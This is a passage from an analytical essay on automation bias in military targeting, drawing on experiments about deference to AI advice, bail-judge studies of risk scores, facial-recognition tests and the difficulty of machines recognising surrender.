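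The results fit this explanation. Average confidence in a first answer was about 55. It was about 66 among people who kept their answer after a disagreement and about 49 among those who changed it, who felt they were more or less guessing. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who saw a larger gap changed their minds more often.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, participants reversed their identifications in 68 per cent of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

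Participants were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to refrain. This is mildly reassuring for a shepherd whom software mistakes for a fighter, but participants still made both kinds of change. None of the participants were soldiers, and the researchers stress that their task does not resemble how armies identify targets.

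### West Point cadets and the public

Soldiers might be less easily swayed than students. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on the taper of its wings, the shape of its wingtips and its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds, in which some of these features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst after their first answer, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested,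 and randomly varied whether its advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Across all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

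Even the adjusted figures are not directly comparable with the 58 and 67 per cent in Holbrook's experiments. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts someone only if her first answer was right. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If they were as accurate in the main rounds, cadets deferred in roughly 11 per cent of the cases where wrong advice contradicted them, and the public in roughly 35 per cent. The time limits probably made people less accurate than in the practice rounds, which would push both figures up. The public still deferred less than Holbrook's participants, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

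A practice score of 52 per cent is hardly better than tossing a coin, so many members of the public had little reason to prefer their own answer. Greater skill at the task does not seem to be enough alone to explain why the cadets resisted bad advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, and those scores did not predict who followed wrong advice.

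Military education may explain the rest of the difference. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they knew more about it than the public did, worried more about its dangers, and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were American volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. But people's trust in AI could have changed a good deal in that time, even if their ability to do the task did not. The researchers acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

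The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

The paper also claims that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to match it. Cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of 516 rounds. If the advice was right in about half of these rounds, they would have rejected nearly all the correct advice they received. The count therefore seems to include many cadets who didn't switch because the advice agreed with their first, correct answer.

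### Why the results differ

| | Australian trainee officers | Holbrook's students and online participants | West Point cadets and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they judged | Whether a filmed person was a threat | Which symbol had marked a building | Whose aircraft it was |
| Time to look | About 20 seconds | 650 milliseconds per photograph | 7 or 10 seconds |
| When the advice came | While they watched | After a first answer | After a first answer |
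| What they knew about its quality | It could be wrong, and they could see some mistakes | It could be wrong, but they could not check it | Whether the adviser had been well tested |
| Effect of wrong advice | None detected | Most people gave way when contradicted | The public gave way about twice as often as cadets |

Visibility partly explains the difference. An Australian cadet who saw the label "rifle" could look at the person's hands, whereas Holbrook's participants had only the memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. But poor visibility does not automatically make people defer. The Australian cadets who saw blurred clips made more mistakes, yet they showed no detectable reliance on the labels. They were also more confident than the cadets who saw clear footage, while the people in Holbrook's experiments who gave way felt they were guessing. People may seek help when they feel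 uncertain, whether or not they are likely to be wrong.

The Australians also had more time. Several said the clips felt slow and lacked urgency, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think cadets under more pressure might have relied on the labels more. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the same advice under long and short time limits.

A warning that the machine can be wrong does not seem to be enough to stop people from trusting it too much. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their warning may have led cadets to ignore the labels, but Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning and most people followed its advice anyway. The Australian cadets could also catch the software's mistakes, and many said that they stopped trusting it after the first one. This was sensible, because half the labels were wrong. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, however,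 the same reaction to one visible error might lead soldiers to ignore many correct warnings.

The experiments also measured influence in different ways. Holbrook and Kahn recorded each person's answer before and after the advice, so they could see every change. The Australian researchers compared clips with different labels and never learned what a cadet would have done otherwise. If labels sometimes helped and sometimes confused people, the average could hide both effects. The cadets' own accounts suggest this may have happened. With blurred footage, 45 per cent of responses to clips with false labels reported a negative effect on the decision, and 22 per cent reported a positive one.

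It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser for comparison. In Kahn's experiment, cadets changed their answer in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1 per cent with a human one, while members of the public did so in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was significant. People who follow bad advice from software might also have followed it from an overconfident sergeant, although software can give the same bad advice to a thousand operators.

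The operator's ability to check the advice matters most in real decision-support systems. A soldier at a checkpoint can compare a label with the object in a man's hand, as the Australian cadets could. When software lists a man as a fighter because of his phone contacts and movements, the reviewer's position is closer to that of Holbrook's participants. She can't see on a screen whether he belongs to an armed group, she may never learn whether the previous name was right, and she may have little time for each one.

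Automation bias can also lead a person not to act because the machine gave no alert, which Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission. They say their design could not detect such errors, and Holbrook's robot always gave an answer, so that study did not test for them either. These errors could kill a man who is trying to surrender. If the software marks weapons and vehicles but has no label for a raised hand or a white cloth, nothing on the screen is false, but the gunner has to notice either one unprompted.

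## Court records on judges who depart from a risk score

If a gunner sees a raised hand that the software has no label for, he should act on what he sees. Psychologists' standard example of this comes from Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl imagined a formula that predicts very accurately whether a certain professor will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

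But broken-leg cases are rare, and people may mistakenly think they have found one. Meehl generally favoured formulas over experts. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl reports that no more than 5 per cent of 136 studies found expert judgement more accurate. Whether people should be free to override software therefore depends on how often they are right when they do.

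The best measurements of this come from decisions about whether to jail people before trial. Jail is a use of force against someone not yet convicted of the charge, and the judge often sees a risk score. Court records later show whether the people she released returned to court and whether police arrested them again.

### What the score includes

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that some American courts use. It estimates how likely a defendant is, if released, to miss a court date, to be arrested for a new crime, or to be arrested for a new violent crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists its nine inputs:

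- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent, with a separate entry for defendants aged 20 or younger
- a charge already pending at the time of the arrest
- a prior misdemeanor conviction
- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a failure to appear in court in the past two years
- an older failure to appear
- a prior sentence to incarceration

The PSA counts a past violent conviction towards two of its three predictions. It leaves out mental illness and almost everything about the incident itself. If two men fought outside a bar, the formula uses the fact that the charge is violent, but not who started the fight or whether one of them was psychotic. According to a California Courts leaflet, the PSA also leaves out drug use, employment, family status and home address.

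The developers left out facts that require interviewing the defendant because adding them did not improve the predictions, according to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019). This is evidence against the idea that talking to a defendant usually reveals something important. It doesn't rule out broken legs, because a fact that matters in one case in a thousand barely changes a formula's average accuracy, even if it decides that case.

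### Nobody sees what a jailed person would have done

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15 per cent) miss court or get arrested. An algorithm would also have released 80, but ten of its choices are people the judge jailed, so no one can know how they would have behaved if released. Of the 70 whom both would release, eight miss court or get arrested. The algorithm's rate could therefore be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the other ten would have done so, to 22.5 per cent, if all of them would have. It could be better than the judge or much worse.

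The same gap affects the data developers use to build the scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research explains that the PSA's developers could use only about 750,000 cases, roughly half of those they had, because in the others the defendant had been detained or the data were incomplete.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang ask whether a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation, and may override it, does better than the algorithm alone. They cite an influential study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018), as showing that an algorithm can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone.

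The study covered 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city used its own risk score, not the PSA. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges released more than half of these people and detained 12 per cent of those the algorithm recommended releasing.

The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate the missing outcomes:

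1. They took all defendants with scores up to some cut-off. For each judge, they plotted the share of these defendants she released against the share of the released who then missed court or got arrested (the misconduct rate).
2. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off went free, including the people whom stricter judges had jailed.
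3. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate.
4. They subtracted the algorithm's rate from each judge's, at the judge's own release rate.

The last step means that a judge does not look like a poor predictor just because she is lenient. If she and the algorithm release the same number of people and hers misbehave more often, she has chosen less well whom to release. Without random assignment, the data would have been nearly useless for this purpose, because the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants.

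### Most judges did worse, and a few may have done better

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. The 90 and 10 per cent figures also appear in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

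The average loss is well established, but the share of judges who beat the algorithm is less certain. The estimate that 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points, so the share who did better could range from almost none to a little over a fifth. When the researchers replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model of the kind Kleinberg's team built, the estimated share who did worse rose to 95 per cent.

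The paper also claims, on weaker evidence, that nearly 70 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Among the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or got arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the court had released everyone. But that estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

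The judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, not by studying the defendant's face. The hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. The study therefore tests people who read a file, who are more like an analyst reviewing a target list than an officer talking to a man on a porch.

### What the better judges knew

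The report contained some *private information*, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm. In one example, a homeless defendant was charged with endangering children, and the algorithm recommended release on condition of reporting in person. A pretrial officer recommended a harsher decision, partly because of evidence of mental illness that might make the defendant dangerous.

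To find out how judges used such facts, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. They called a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise, so a judge with an 85 per cent probability of being worse still counted as high-skill. Even so, the high-skill judges as a group had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points above it. Luck does not seem to explain the difference, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

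High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in the score in much the same way. They differed more in their use of private information. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

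The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about what they consider when deciding whether to require money for release. High-skill judges were about 16 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to give above-median importance to a group of facts that included mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. For demographic facts, mainly race, low-skill judges were 19 points more likely to give above-median importance. With only 28 judges, both differences are of borderline statistical significance, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

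Court records support part of this account. High-skill judges imposed drug and alcohol conditions, such as treatment, 9.3 percentage points more often than other judges. The difference for mental health conditions was only 1.3 points, with a standard error of 1.1, so there may be no real difference. This is at most suggestive evidence that high-skill judges make good use of facts about mental illness.

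These conditions also make it less clear that the high-skill judges were better at prediction. If a judge orders treatment and the defendant then stays out of trouble, she may have changed his behaviour rather than predicted it. Knowing that a defendant is ill can therefore be useful even if it does not improve anyone's forecast.

Private information can also be a distraction. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just held a hearing for a defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rates in unrelated cases fell by 5.4 percentage points, with a drop of 10 points for non-white defendants and almost none for white defendants. Only low-skill judges showed the drop, and it brought no detectable fall in misconduct among the people released. The judges had reacted to a vivid event that had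 almost no bearing on the defendants in front of them. A soldier whose patrol lost someone the day before may react the same way.

Judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. This may well be a coincidence, because the researchers tested several characteristics, including experience, gender and party, and only a law enforcement background was significant.

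### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which judges would see the PSA. The judge had to decide whether to release the arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. Imai and colleagues' first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated set of 1,891 first arrests. An earlier version by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gives the counts:

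| | PSA withheld from judge | PSA shown to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Judges disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when they had not seen it and in 24 per cent when they had. Seeing it did influence them, but far less than a robot's random advice influenced the online volunteers, who mostly deferred to it. Judges demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the PSA slightly changed which defendants had to post bail but not how many.

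The trial can show whether the PSA made judges more accurate, even though nobody knows what every defendant would have done if released without bail. Because defendants were randomly assigned, about the same number in each group would have stayed out of trouble if released this way. Suppose that number is 80 out of 100. If judges give signature bonds to 65 of these 80 when they see the PSA and to 62 when they do not, they have needlessly demanded cash from 15 people with the PSA and 18 without it. The difference is three whether the true number is 80 or 90. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not change the judges' overall error rate.

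The researchers also estimated how the PSA would have done alone. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results, but the range was narrow enough to show that the PSA would have made more errors than the judges. It would have led to cash bail for more people who would have committed no crime. A large language model also did worse than the judges. The researchers stress that the data are interim and serve to illustrate a method.

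### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The algorithm outperformed most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the judges outperformed the PSA in Dane County. The studies covered different places and scores, and they also used different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judges required it in about 25 per cent.

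A formula can rank people by risk better than judges do and still make more errors because its cut-off is too strict. Suppose 15 of 100 arrested people would offend if released. A strict formula flags 36 people for bail, including ten of the 15, so it flags 26 people needlessly and misses five offenders, for 31 errors. Judges require bail from 25 people, including six of the 15, for 28 errors. If the formula also flagged only 25 people, it might catch eight offenders and make 24 errors. The Dane County result is therefore compatible with judges having no useful private information.

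The count also depends on how bad each error is. Let the harm of releasing someone who would offend be 1, the harm of needless bail be *c*, and the chance that a person would offend be *p*. Bail then has the lower expected harm only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). When both errors are equally bad, this threshold is 50 per cent, and few defendants would reach it if offending is as rare as in the mid-Atlantic city. If needless bail is only a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to 9 per cent. The 2020 analysis likewise suggested that the PSA's recommendations were too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. The formula does not determine *c*, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research quotes the Supreme Court's view that detention before trial is a "carefully limited exception", which suggests that *c* should not be tiny.

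### Following a score for other reasons

Judges may follow a recommendation without believing it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases a man against advice may be blamed if the man kills someone, while a judge who followed the advice can point to it.

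*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Afterwards they went back to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed throughout. A commander who expects an inquiry might defer to software for the same reason, even if he has seen a relevant fact that the software lacks.

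A review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers still know little about how responses vary between judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) adds that the design of an experiment may affect how judges respond, so the Dane County results might not carry over to a court where judges see a score in every case.

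### From the courtroom to the checkpoint

Judges have more time to decide than soldiers under attack, and a court can correct some of their mistakes. A detained defendant can ask for a new bail hearing, though he may have lost his job by then, but a killing cannot be reversed. This strengthens the case for letting a person veto an attack, even if many vetoes turn out to be unnecessary. It does not support letting a person attack someone whom the software has cleared. The bail studies combine overrides that release defendants with overrides that detain them, so their averages do not show how well people would use a power only to veto attacks.

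The level of risk is also very different. The mid-Atlantic figures imply that about 29 per cent of the people judges released against the algorithm's advice later missed court or were arrested, compared with 14 per cent of those released on its advice. That difference makes the score useful to a court, but about 71 per cent of the first group did neither, and most of the misconduct was an arrest of some kind, not necessarily for violence. A soldier who treated the top score as proof of an attack would nearly always be wrong.

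Defendants cannot easily change their old convictions to get a better score, but fighters who learn which signs a system looks for can hide their rifles or make a shepherd look like a fighter. They can fool people as well, and the bail records don't show whether people or software would be harder to fool.

Bail judges in the city were allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so more accurate predictions meant better decisions. In war, surrender overrides a formula, as the broken leg does, but it does so by removing the permission to shoot, regardless of how it affects the odds.

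Researchers could not easily repeat the bail studies with soldiers. They would need strict and lenient units that meet similar people at random, and a record of everyone the soldiers chose not to shoot and what those people did next. Armies investigate some of the people they kill, but may keep no record of a man who walks past a checkpoint unharmed.

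## What automated systems detect, infer and miss about a person

A clerk who computes a bail score has a file with the defendant's name on it, whereas a camera at a checkpoint provides only an image of a stranger. To help the soldiers, a system would have to work out who the man is, what he is holding and doing, what he probably intends and what is happening around him. Software uses a different method for each task, and researchers have tested some methods much better than others.

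### Matching a face to a file

A system has to connect a person to a database entry through a document, a fingerprint, a phone or a face before it can obtain their recorded history. Face-matching software turns a photograph into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every stored photograph and gives each pair a similarity score. It returns the stored faces that score above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the software produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones.

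In 2025 Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, published tests of two facial recognition programs, using photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets and a database of about 180,000 police photographs. In 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, the newer program's top match was always the right person, according to *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). With a suitable threshold, the program also produced no false matches for people who were not in the database.

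The photographs allow 3,914 searches for people who are not in the database. A program that makes no mistakes in that many independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 1 in 1,300, or 77 false matches among 100,000 strangers. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because the photographs show only 401 people. Even so, no soldier could come close to this performance from memory.

British police were still using an older program at the time of the tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) found that at a high threshold this program made no false matches but missed 8 per cent of the real ones. At a lower threshold it produced a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people and 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces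 knew the system was biased but successfully lobbied to use it, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects. So an error rate depends partly on what the users want from the software. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* tested a third program, which matches faces in live video, and found no statistically significant demographic differences at two of the three thresholds.

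Conditions at a checkpoint would be worse than in the tests of still photographs, where the faces were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. A 4K camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a width of about 230 metres at a distance of 200 metres, so the eyes of the man with the rifle would be about one pixel apart. A zoom lens would help, but a person or a system would have to point it at him. *FRTE Demographics*, from the American government's standards institute, NIST, notes that missed matches depend strongly on image quality, and that poor lighting makes them more common for dark-skinned people.

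Bigger databases also make false matches more likely. The British national database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, about a hundred times as many as the test database. If a program wrongly matched one in 10,000 strangers to someone in the smaller database, it would wrongly match about one in 100 to someone in the larger one, unless the police raised the threshold.

British police have people check facial recognition results. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the algorithm will make no decisions, that trained operators compare the faces, and that an investigating officer reviews any match they confirm. Soldiers with a man walking towards them may have to act without these checks. Even if they get a correct match, they learn from it only which file is his.

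### Rifles, hands and postures

To build an object detector, people draw boxes around objects in many pictures and label them "rifle", "truck" or "person". Developers then adjust the software until it reproduces those labels. For a new picture, the software outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Pose software estimates the position of a person's joints, so it can detect that the person's wrists are above their head. Action recognition compares successive frames, which may show that the person has just put something down.

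Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, wrote that even the most sophisticated vision systems could not reliably recognize objects in real time while moving through varied surroundings in natural light. That judgement was about the technology of 2015 and shouldn't be read as a limit on today's systems. Großwald's *Britain Gains Access to Ukraine's Battlefield-AI Corpus* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry has five million annotated battlefield images. According to the ministry, whose account is unaudited, models trained on these images already run an automated target-detection system.

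But the number of images doesn't show how often such a system mistakes a camera for a rifle. The Australian Army Research Centre wrote that there was no evidence yet that vision AI reduces error or improves ethical decisions, partly because there had been little empirical testing. The experiment with Australian cadets doesn't provide that evidence, because it measured how people respond to labels, not how accurately software produces them.

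A useful test would give separate error rates for rifles, cameras, sticks and crutches at several distances. An average over easy and hard objects could look excellent even if the system made errors that would kill someone.

### Guessing what a person intends

Software can record how a man moves, or whom he phones and from where, and compare this with the behaviour of people whom an army already regards as attackers or fighters. This measures how closely he resembles them, but no sensor measures what he intends. If past attackers walked straight up to a barrier without slowing down, a deaf shepherd who does the same will get a high score. A man who phones three fighters every week may be a fighter, but he may also be their brother or the only mechanic in the valley.

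Detecting intention is harder to test than face matching. The National Physical Laboratory knew who was in each photograph, whereas someone testing an intention detector has to find out what people intended. If soldiers shoot a man because the system flagged him, nobody learns whether he would have attacked, just as nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The problem gets worse if the army records everyone it kills as a fighter and uses those records to train the next version of the system.

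Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that armies may substitute statistical inference for the qualitative judgements that the laws of war require. A statistical score can be legitimate evidence, as an informant's tip can, but it does not settle whether a person is a lawful target.

Language models could use much more context than earlier software. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes how an agent built around such a model can plan a task, query databases, direct sensors and repeat the process until it has an answer. A commander might type that one of several trucks probably contains a hostage and ask which one. The agent could search all the available video and report that three cameras had picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes. Davidovic argues that before such agents,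 developers had to program a goal like this in advance. An agent could also connect a patrol's note about vehicles near a tree line at dusk to heat readings from the previous night.

This is another reason to qualify the claim that machines miss context. In principle, the same kind of agent could connect the man on the checkpoint camera with a call his sister made an hour earlier to say he was ill. Davidovic offers these cases as arguments about what such agents could do, not as test results, and considers it unclear how far armies have got with them. The agent selects which fragments to rely on and determines when it has enough, so she also worries that the commander may see only a truck's number and a probability, without realizing that both depend on a patch of blue cloth.

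### Words and surroundings

Systems can also collect facts from what people write and say. Software can transcribe and translate speech, and a language model can then summarize or classify the text. Wind, distance and dialect can cause errors in the transcript. Even a perfect transcript may be ambiguous. For example, "the guests arrive tonight" could refer to a wedding or an ambush.

Some of this software helps identify civilians and protected sites that an attack could harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from the data company Palantir that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The user chooses the search radius and the data, but the search always includes an American list of protected sites. Because that list can be out of date, a related program can scan documents, videos and social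 media posts for signs of civilians, which an analyst then confirms or rejects.

Software can search material that a targeting staff could not read in time, but it may find nothing about a family that has no phone and that no aid worker has photographed. An empty result could mean that the house is empty or that nobody has recorded the people in it.

### Four causes of error

A system can miss a fact about a person because its sensors didn't detect it, the training labels had no category for it, the system used a proxy (a measurable feature that stands in for the fact), or the same sign means different things in different places. The table gives possible examples, not measured failures.

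| | Not sensed | Not in the labels | Replaced by a proxy | Meaning varies by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Smoke hides his raised hands | The labels include "person" and "rifle" but not "surrendering" | Anyone close to a rifle counts as a fighter | Armies and kinds of unit use different signals |
| Wounds | The camera cannot show that he is unconscious | Few training images show casualties | Lying flat counts as taking cover | A man lying in a field may be a casualty, a sniper or a farmer asleep at noon |
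| Disability | Nobody can see that he is deaf | A crutch gets the closest available label, "rifle" | Failure to stop counts as defiance | Some people use factory-made crutches and others use a branch |
| Armed civilians | The sheep are outside the picture | The only label is "armed person" | A rifle counts as membership of an armed group | People carry rifles for hunting, guarding animals or celebrating |

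Each cause needs a different remedy. A better camera may reveal the raised hands, and more examples can teach a detector to tell a crutch from a rifle. Neither helps when the system has correctly identified a shepherd's rifle. Sparrow suggests that a weapon might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm, but a shepherd carrying a rifle would also fit this description.

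Training material affects which facts a system can register. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukraine's collection includes strike footage, surveillance video and recordings of targets taking evasive action. Such footage should help developers build software that follows a person who runs. Its value for recognising surrender depends on how many surrendering people it shows and whether annotators labelled them. Strike footage may contain few examples, because it shows people whom someone had decided to attack.

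Developers can add categories for a system to recognize. *ATRACT* (2026) concerns a robotic system to support casualty triage, and cites research on recognizing human actions in drone video. A rescue drone can treat every motionless person as a possible casualty because a mistake only wastes a trip, but if a weapon followed the same rule, a sniper could easily avoid attack by lying still. The laws of war also protect wounded fighters only if their wounds have left them defenceless, so detecting blood would not be enough to establish that someone is protected.

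Disability can cause errors even when the system has a label for surrender. If the label requires both wrists above the head, a man with a paralysed shoulder can't meet it. A soldier may be no better than a camera at detecting deafness or psychosis, but a soldier who gets no response to a shout can wave, point or wait. Designers could give a machine a loudspeaker, a light and instructions to try both, but they would have to think of deaf people beforehand.

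### Recognizing surrender

Sparrow points out that signals of surrender vary between countries and between types of unit, so a system would need to recognize more than raised hands. Tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. Aircraft in combat with each other have no widely accepted way to surrender.

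Sparrow argues that recognizing surrender means recognizing three intentions. The person intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so clear that failing to see it would be unreasonable. One could object that the law requires only that the person clearly express an intention to surrender and attempt nothing hostile. A machine that went by these outward signs would spare most people who sincerely gave up.

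An automated weapon would have more trouble with people who pretend to surrender. If it spares everyone with raised hands, fighters can raise their hands whenever it arrives and pick up their rifles when it leaves. If its designers make it ignore the raised hands of people who have done this before, it may kill someone who is sincere the second time. Sparrow adds that a drone cannot take prisoners. People who surrender to it when no troops are nearby to hold them would be within their rights to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time, so picking up a rifle again does not always show that the surrender was false.

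People also miss surrenders, so a machine need not be perfect to be an improvement. Sparrow distinguishes three standards for a machine: the performance of actual soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and perfection. If, to use invented figures, soldiers in the field recognize 80 of every 100 surrenders and would recognize 95 with every reasonable effort, a machine that recognized 90 would meet only the first standard.

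The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose work Sparrow cites, argues that targeting systems in general should be compared with actual soldiers. If the aim is to reduce killing, this standard is hard to reject, because the machine in the example would spare ten more people out of every hundred. Sparrow replies that someone who surrenders has a right not to be attacked, and that an army owes that person at least as much care when it sends a robot as when it sends a soldier. On that view, the machine must spare at least 95 out of every hundred. Arkin's standard also requires an army to know how often its own soldiers miss a surrender, which is hard to find out because most of the people who could report it are dead.

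Sparrow considers several ways around the problem:

- *Human permission.* The weapon could ask a person before every attack. It would then be useless when the enemy jams its communications, and during that attack it would not be autonomous.
- *Restricted targets.* It could attack only people who are firing. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when it came near, which they are entitled to do.
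- *Beacons.* Troops could carry a device that transmits a surrender signal. Militias are unlikely to have one, and a soldier who lost his could not surrender to the machine.
- *Restricted settings.* Armies could use autonomous weapons only in settings such as naval or tank warfare, where the signals are easier to recognize.

He thinks the last option is the most promising, though it would exclude much of the fighting in which people on foot surrender. In *A next-generation protective emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues propose an emblem for non-combatants that works across several frequencies. The emblem could suit an ambulance, but a shepherd is unlikely to carry it.

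### Screening 100,000 men

An accurate system can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2,000 of the 100,000 men in a province are fighters, meaning people whom the army may lawfully attack. A system that flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the other men would flag 1,800 fighters and 4,900 men who are not fighters.

The system correctly flags 1,800 fighters. It also wrongly flags 4,900 of the other 98,000 men (5 per cent). Only 1,800 of the 6,700 men it flags, about 27 per cent, are fighters. In general, if *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged people who are fighters is *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

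In the same example, a careful reviewer removes 80 per cent of the false names and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the true ones. A second reviewer approves every name.

| | Fighters on the list | Others on the list | Share correct | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% | 200 |
| Careful reviewer | 1,620 | 980 | 62% | 380 |
| Reviewer who approves everything | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% | 200 |

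The careful reviewer makes a large difference, but 980 men who are not fighters remain on the list. That might be tolerable if the army only wants to question the men on it, but if the army intends to kill them, more than a third of the dead would not be fighters.

An officer who hears that a system "detects 90 per cent of fighters" may think that a flagged man has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter. Scores shown on a screen can encourage this mistake. NIST warns that a face-matching score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person.

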